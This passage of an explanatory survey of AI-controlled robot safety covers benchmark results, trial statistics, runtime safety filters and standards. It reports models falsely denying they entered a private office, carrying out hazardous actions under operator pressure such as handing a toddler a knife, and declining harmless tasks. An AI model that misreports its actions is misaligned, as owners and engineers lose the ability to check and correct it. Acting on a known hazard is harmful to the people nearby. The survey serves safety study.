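Even the refusals were sometimes fragile. Of the 69 refusals to stab the doll that came before the arm moved, 35 were based on the possibility that it was a real infant. If a clearer image had removed that doubt, the models might not have refused. The models also seem to check for danger at the start of a task and seldom afterward. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals on the physical robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those the evidence of danger was already visible in the first image.

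### When the instruction is harmless

Robots will more often get an ordinary request in a room with a hazard nobody mentioned than a request to hurt someone. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) includes 11 tasks with such hazards. In one, a person asks the robot to move a knife off a cutting board, but the only free surface is a child's toy box. In another, the robot has to put away something that needs to stay cold, but the laboratory's records show that it is a *Salmonella* culture, which doesn't belong in the available fridge. The model always receives the information that reveals the hazard. If it declines, a scripted operator urges it up to three times to go ahead.

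Across six models, the share of runs that ended in the hazardous action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with a simulated arm. In text or single-image versions of the knife task, models chose the toy box for the knife in 4 of 240 runs. When they worked step by step and saw the result of each action, they put the knife there in 69 of 120 runs.

In 55% of the unsafe runs where the models worked step by step, their output flagged the hazard before they acted, and in 32% it never mentioned the hazard. A written warning helps if someone is reading the output and can stop the arm, but an unsupervised robot logs the warning and still puts the knife in the toy box.

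The whole increase came from the three models with openly available weights. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% in chat to 80% with the arm. The three closed models showed no measurable rise. GPT-6 Astra, which is closed, stayed at or below 10% throughout, which is hard to reconcile with its 97 attempts in 100 RoboHarm trials.

The two tests differ in several ways that might explain the gap in their results. SayDo's models call ready-made skills such as "pour", including one for speaking to the operator. But Sun and colleagues also let models write programs with ready-made skills, and refusals stayed low. Alt's simulator score counts only hazardous actions that the robot carried out, so a robot that tried one and failed could appear safe, though this seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. SayDo's prompts also describe the working day around each task, including standing procedures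 and earlier jobs, which may lead a model to look at the scene more carefully. Nobody has yet run the same model on both sets of tasks with the same controls to find out which differences matter.

Caution has drawbacks too. Alt found that the safest models sometimes declined or stopped to ask when there was no hazard. Owners may well replace a robot that refuses harmless tasks, such as moving a wooden spoon, with one that asks fewer questions.

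### A knife for a toddler and a denial about an office

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models on six everyday scenarios. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The models nearly always responded helpfully, honestly and safely to text descriptions of the scenarios. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much less safely.

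Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another scenario, Fable 5.1 denied in 62 of 100 simulations that it had entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

The researchers warn that they designed the experiments to bring out failures, so the figures aren't real-world rates. The 30% applies to one scenario and doesn't mean that a household robot running Haiku would hand over a knife on 30% of its errands or in 30% of homes with toddlers.

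The two results need different remedies. A model that fails to understand a scene needs better images, a better estimate of who and what is in the room, or a rule outside the model that keeps knives away from children. Better perception wouldn't correct the denials about the office, because the model had already identified the truth as at least a possibility and reported something else.

False reports are especially harmful when nobody is watching. An owner who comes home after a day away may have only the robot's account of what happened. If the robot falsely reports that it stayed out of the office, the owner has no reason to check whether it knocked anything over there, and an engineer who counts failures from such reports will count too few. A separate record of the robot's position, which the model can't edit, would show that it went in. Regulators were in a similar position after the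 Cruise crash, when the company gave them an incomplete account that omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose a robot went through 300 trials and never did anything dangerous. If its true chance of failure per trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of that clean record is:

P(no failures) = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A robot that fails in 1% of trials has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a robot that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 300 trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. For other numbers of failure-free trials, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

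The limit isn't an estimate. The robot may never fail at all, but 300 trials can't distinguish that robot from one that fails once in 150. For a household robot that runs ten errands a day, the limits work out as follows:

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures per year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 347 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 36 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3.6 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.4 |

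A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A clean test record may give little assurance that a system won't fail. Remote Agent's deadlock did not appear in 300 hours of tests. By the same reasoning, that result was consistent with a rate of up to one deadlock in 100 hours, and therefore with a chance of up to 38% of at least one during the two-day test on Deep Space 1.

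The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the situations the robot will meet. Running five scenes 60 times each gives 300 trials, but they test only five situations. If a robot passes all five scenes, and they are a random sample of what it will encounter, the 95% upper limit on the share of scenes it would fail is 45%. Repeating the same scenes more times doesn't lower that limit. Alt therefore treats each of SayDo's 11 tasks, rather than each of its thousands of runs, as the unit of evidence.

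Rare, severe failures are even harder to measure. Waymo's 270 million miles are enough to compare injury crashes. But even if there were no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on the estimated death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, close to the rate for all American traffic.

Showing that a system is dangerous takes far fewer trials than showing that it is safe. Haiku's 30 knife failures in 100 runs put its failure rate in that scenario between about 22% and 40%, and a designer can start on a repair the same day. The maker of a household robot would need about 3 million errands without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it injures somebody on fewer than one errand in a million. One robot running ten errands a day would take more than 800 years. A thousand robots could do it in 300 days, if they worked in ordinary, occupied homes and nobody changed the software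 during that time.

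## Safety limits that do not depend on the planner

A safety filter is a separate component that blocks or changes any command that would break a stated physical limit, such as a minimum distance from people, no matter which planner issued the command. This can reduce the need to repeat a long safety trial every time the planner changes.

A safety filter needs only a few quantities to keep a robot from hitting somebody: where the nearest person is, how fast the robot is moving, and how quickly it can brake. The planner needs to know much more, even to deliver a mug, including facts about tables, doors, grips and what the robot's owner means by "my mug". Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers can therefore verify the filter more easily than the planner. Verifying the filter doesn't take more work as the planner becomes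 more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after a planner update.

In their main example, a human takes the planner's place. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system didn't need information about why the pilot had stopped responding or what the exercise was for.

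### Simplex and the stopping distance

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex design to the late 1990s. In Simplex, an advanced controller does the task and does not need to be verified. A simple, verified backup controller can only keep the system safe. A decision module switches to the backup when the advanced controller's next action might be unsafe, and switches back once the system is safe and stable (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025).

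The module has to switch early enough for the backup to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent a collision. The module therefore has to test whether the backup could still prevent a collision after the next command.

For a wheeled robot whose backup is to brake, this takes one formula:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2b)

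Here v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. At 1.5 m/s, with a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 3 m/s², the robot travels 0.3 m before it starts to brake and 0.375 m while braking, or about 0.68 m in all. At twice the speed it needs 2.1 m.

Suppose the module checks ten times a second and a person is standing 0.9 m ahead. Another tenth of a second at full speed would leave 0.75 m, which is enough room to stop, so the module allows it. At the next check, another tenth would leave 0.6 m, which is too little, so the module switches to the backup and the robot stops about 7 cm from the person. If the person were walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they would cover 1.1 m in the 0.7 s it takes to stop, so the robot would have to begin stopping from 1.8 m away.

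Braking is easy to verify, but some systems need a more complicated backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks while the system runs. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

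### The control barrier condition

A Simplex robot may drive at full speed until the last moment and then brake hard. A control barrier function slows it gradually. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the state x that is at least 0 when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −a × h(x)

where a is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches 0, it has to fall more slowly, and at 0 it can't fall at all. A robot that starts out safe and always satisfies the condition therefore stays safe.

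Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a person who is standing still, and it must stay at least 0.5 m away. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. Driving at speed v reduces h at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

v ≤ a × (d − 0.5)

With a = 1 per second, the limit is 2 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m, 1 m/s at 1.5 m, and zero at 0.5 m. If the planner requests 1.5 m/s, the filter doesn't change the command until the robot is 2 m from the person, then reduces the speed a little at every step. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the limit drops by 1 m/s. It is then negative at distances below 1.5 m, so the robot has to back away.

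For a robot with many joints, the filter usually selects the allowed command closest to the planner's by solving a small optimisation problem at every step. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes tests of such a filter on TOCABI, a real humanoid with 33 joints. The tests included limits on where its hands could go and obstacle avoidance while a person controlled it remotely.

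The constant a has to suit the robot's brakes. With a = 5, the filter wouldn't slow a robot moving at 1.5 m/s until it was 0.3 m from the limit, but the robot needs 0.375 m to stop even with no delay. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated a point that had to stay inside a strip, although its rewards lay outside, and used a barrier filter that ignored the point's limited acceleration. With a constant of 0.5, the point stayed inside in 99.95% of the runs where that was possible, but with a constant of 3 it stayed inside in none of them.

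*CBF-RL* (2025) uses a barrier filter only during training, to correct a humanoid's policy as it learns to climb stairs. The policy may learn the limit itself, but the trained robot has no separate component to catch the policy's mistakes.

### Reachability and shields for learned policies

Reachability analysis works out which states still leave the robot a way to avoid harm, given what its motors and brakes can do. For the robot approaching a person, the answer is a maximum speed at each distance. The table compares it with the barrier limit for a = 1, assuming braking at 3 m/s² and no delay:

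| Distance to person | Barrier limit | Fastest speed that still allows a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.7 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

Reachability lets the robot work faster, but a robot at the right-hand limit has no margin if its brakes are weaker than expected. The exact calculation is also practical only for simple systems. With 100 possible values for each variable, two variables, position and speed, give 10,000 combinations, while 12 variables give 10²⁴.

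Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate the answer. They often call a filter around a learned policy a shield, particularly if it also works during training. In FAITH, one network estimates the worst harm that would follow an action if the robot then did its best to avoid harm. Another uses these estimates to adjust the policy's commands. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid that had to stay out of an area representing a person, with 4,096 runs for each result:

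| Filter | Safe while walking | Walking score | Safe after a push |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% |
| Barrier, constant 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% |
| Barrier, constant 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% |

Any of these filters is far better than none. FAITH does well in every column, whereas each barrier filter gives up either walking performance or safety. After a push, FAITH leads the best barrier filter by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance.

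If a push is too hard for the robot to both stay upright and avoid the person, FAITH makes it fall away from them. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this on a real G1, with boxes in place of the person, but reported no success rate for the hardware tests. FAITH also lacks the formal guarantee that makes a simple filter attractive, because it relies on a network's estimates of future harm, which an engineer cannot check by hand as they can the braking formula.

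### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency switch that cuts the power stops an ordinary industrial machine safely, but it makes a walking humanoid fall over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens describe this as the main obstacle to certifying humanoids for industry. The robot's safe state is standing still, which requires its balancing software to keep working. If the command to stop arrives mid-step, the robot has to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

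Researchers put a G1 robot in a work cell with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who enters. Certified equipment handled everything up to the wireless stop command, but nobody could certify the robot's response to that command. When the researchers cut the connection in four ways, three times each, the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%.

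The robot took 0.3 to 1 s to stop. ISO 13855, a standard for placing protective devices, turns the total response time T into a minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

S = K × T + C

K is a person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking, and C allows for how far somebody can reach in before the curtain detects them. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 s, but that appears to include only the usual wireless delay. With the longest delay the system tolerates, the response takes about 1.3 s, which is also the longest stop in their tests. If the curtain detects objects 30 mm across, C is 0.13 m, and the required distance is 1.9 m for the shorter response time and 2.2 m for the longer one. The whole cell measures 3 m by 1.5 m, and the robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

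A humanoid could instead check whether it can still stop upright. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict this and reports using it on a real robot. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) use one network to estimate the chance of a successful stop and another to estimate how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable five times in a row. Otherwise its joints go into damping mode, where they resist movement but don't hold it up.

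In simulation, the check approved 31 of 797 stops that would have failed. It also rejected 1,491 of 15,364 that would have succeeded, so the robot would have gone down unnecessarily about one time in ten.

Long and colleagues then triggered the stop on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of five motions, 30 times each. The stop failed 28 times on the hardest motion and between one and three times on each of the others. They also report a 50% failure rate for the second-hardest motion, which doesn't match their count of one in 30. The hardware result is much weaker evidence than the simulation because they hadn't recorded the robot's pose and inferred the falls from the outputs of the same networks they were testing.

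For some tasks, a safety filter has to do more than avoid harm. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) describes a filter for a four-legged Unitree Go2 that has to jump a 25 cm gap. In simulation, a filter that only avoided harm rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also required the robot to reach the far side often got it across, but left it vulnerable to falling as it landed. The filter that worked best also required the robot to stay safe after landing, and the researchers demonstrated it on a real Go2.

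Stopping in its lane is sensible for a car when somebody may be underneath it, as in the Cruise crash, but dangerous on a fast freeway with traffic behind. The backup controller therefore needs some information about the situation to decide whether to stop, which makes it harder to verify and means it can make some of the same mistakes as the planner.

### What a filter can't catch

A filter works only if the few facts it relies on are right. If the camera misses a person crouching behind a table, h(x) stays well within the safe range and the filter allows full speed. Using the planner's camera for the filter saves money, but one missed detection can make both fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that learned components can share faults, so adding a second neural network may not help much. The paper recommends using different algorithms or kinds of sensor, such as a laser scanner alongside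 a camera.

Outdated sensor data is also a problem. The laser scanner in FAITH's hardware tests updates ten times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 16 cm between scans.

The filter's estimate of braking performance may also be wrong. If a wet floor halves the deceleration in the earlier example, the robot needs 1.05 m to stop instead of 0.68 m, so a filter that leaves 0.75 m will let it hit the person. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model. A designer can assume the worst plausible floor, but the robot will then move more slowly on dry floors too.

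The most important weakness of these limits is that many harms do not depend on distance or speed. A robot can satisfy every limit in this section while gently handing somebody the wrong medicine or carefully putting a knife in a toddler's hand. A filter could forbid giving knives to children, but it would have to recognise knives and children, which is the kind of perception that the planner gets wrong.

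A simple check could catch a few such harms. A barcode reader could compare each medicine package with the owner's prescription and keep the gripper closed if they don't match. That check would not depend on the planner's reasoning, although it would miss a package with the wrong barcode. Nobody can write a separate check for every harmful errand, so while a distance filter gives people good reason to trust a robot not to run into them, they would need other evidence before trusting it with medicine.

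### Barriers and remote experts

The simplest limit is to keep people away from the robot. Figure's robots worked for about 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025 and moved more than 90,000 metal parts. According to Market Business News, BMW's account of the pilot mentions additional safety barriers and partitions. A solid barrier works without detecting anyone or predicting what the robot will do. But barriers are no use in a home, where the robot has to be near people to help them.

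Companies and regulators can also restrict where a robot operates, as California did with Waymo's cars on freeways. This keeps the robot out of situations it handles badly, provided that somebody has identified them and the robot can tell where the boundary is.

1X lets owners of its home robot, NEO, schedule remote experts to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks. An expert may well notice that the robot is holding the wrong medicine, which a distance filter can't detect. But owners schedule this help for tasks they expect to be difficult, and an ordinary errand can go wrong without warning.

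Remote help is also too slow to replace automatic braking. If sending video and commands adds 0.3 s and the remote expert takes 1 s to react, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels almost 2 m before it starts to brake. The robot therefore needs its own collision filter and can use the expert for decisions that can wait.

How much attention a robot needs from an expert depends on whether the expert watches all the time or only answers requests. Suppose a robot runs ten errands a day, one needs help, and the expert spends six minutes understanding the scene and solving the problem. In an eight-hour shift, one expert could help at most 80 robots, and fewer in practice because many owners will need help at the same time, such as at breakfast. If the robot can't tell when it needs help, somebody has to watch it throughout, and an expert who watches several robots at once may miss the one that is about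 to make a mistake. Market Business News gives no figures for NEO's waiting times or how many robots each expert supervises, but it says buyers need to know when an operator connects and what the robot records in their home.

### What current rules require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Its first part, revised in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), covers emergency stops, speed monitoring, stopping time and distance, separation from people, and limits on force. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application can be shown to be safe for people to work alongside. For example, a harmless arm may become dangerous if its sponge is replaced with a knife.

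ISO 10218 applies to workplaces that are closed to the public and whose operators are working adults. It explicitly excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, so it doesn't cover a robot that fetches mugs in a home.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a vehicle's sensors or software can't handle a situation. Most failures caused by differences between a robot's planning model and reality are of this kind. Ding and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that there was not yet a dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoid robots, which have to balance.

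The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Some older summaries give the start date as 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected.

The regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to travel safely within a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. It also provides for a supervisor who receives alerts and can stop a machine, restart it or bring it to a safe position, according to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by the European farm-machinery association CEMA.

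A European Parliament summary lists six higher-risk categories that need an outside assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That would probably include a filter that keeps learning after sale, but not a fixed braking formula. It is less clear whether it would include a network like FAITH's, which learns only before the robot goes into use.

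In July 2026, the European Union also changed how the regulation fits with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people, to which both laws could have applied. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers could sell robots under the new machinery rules for up to 18 months before the AI requirements take effect.
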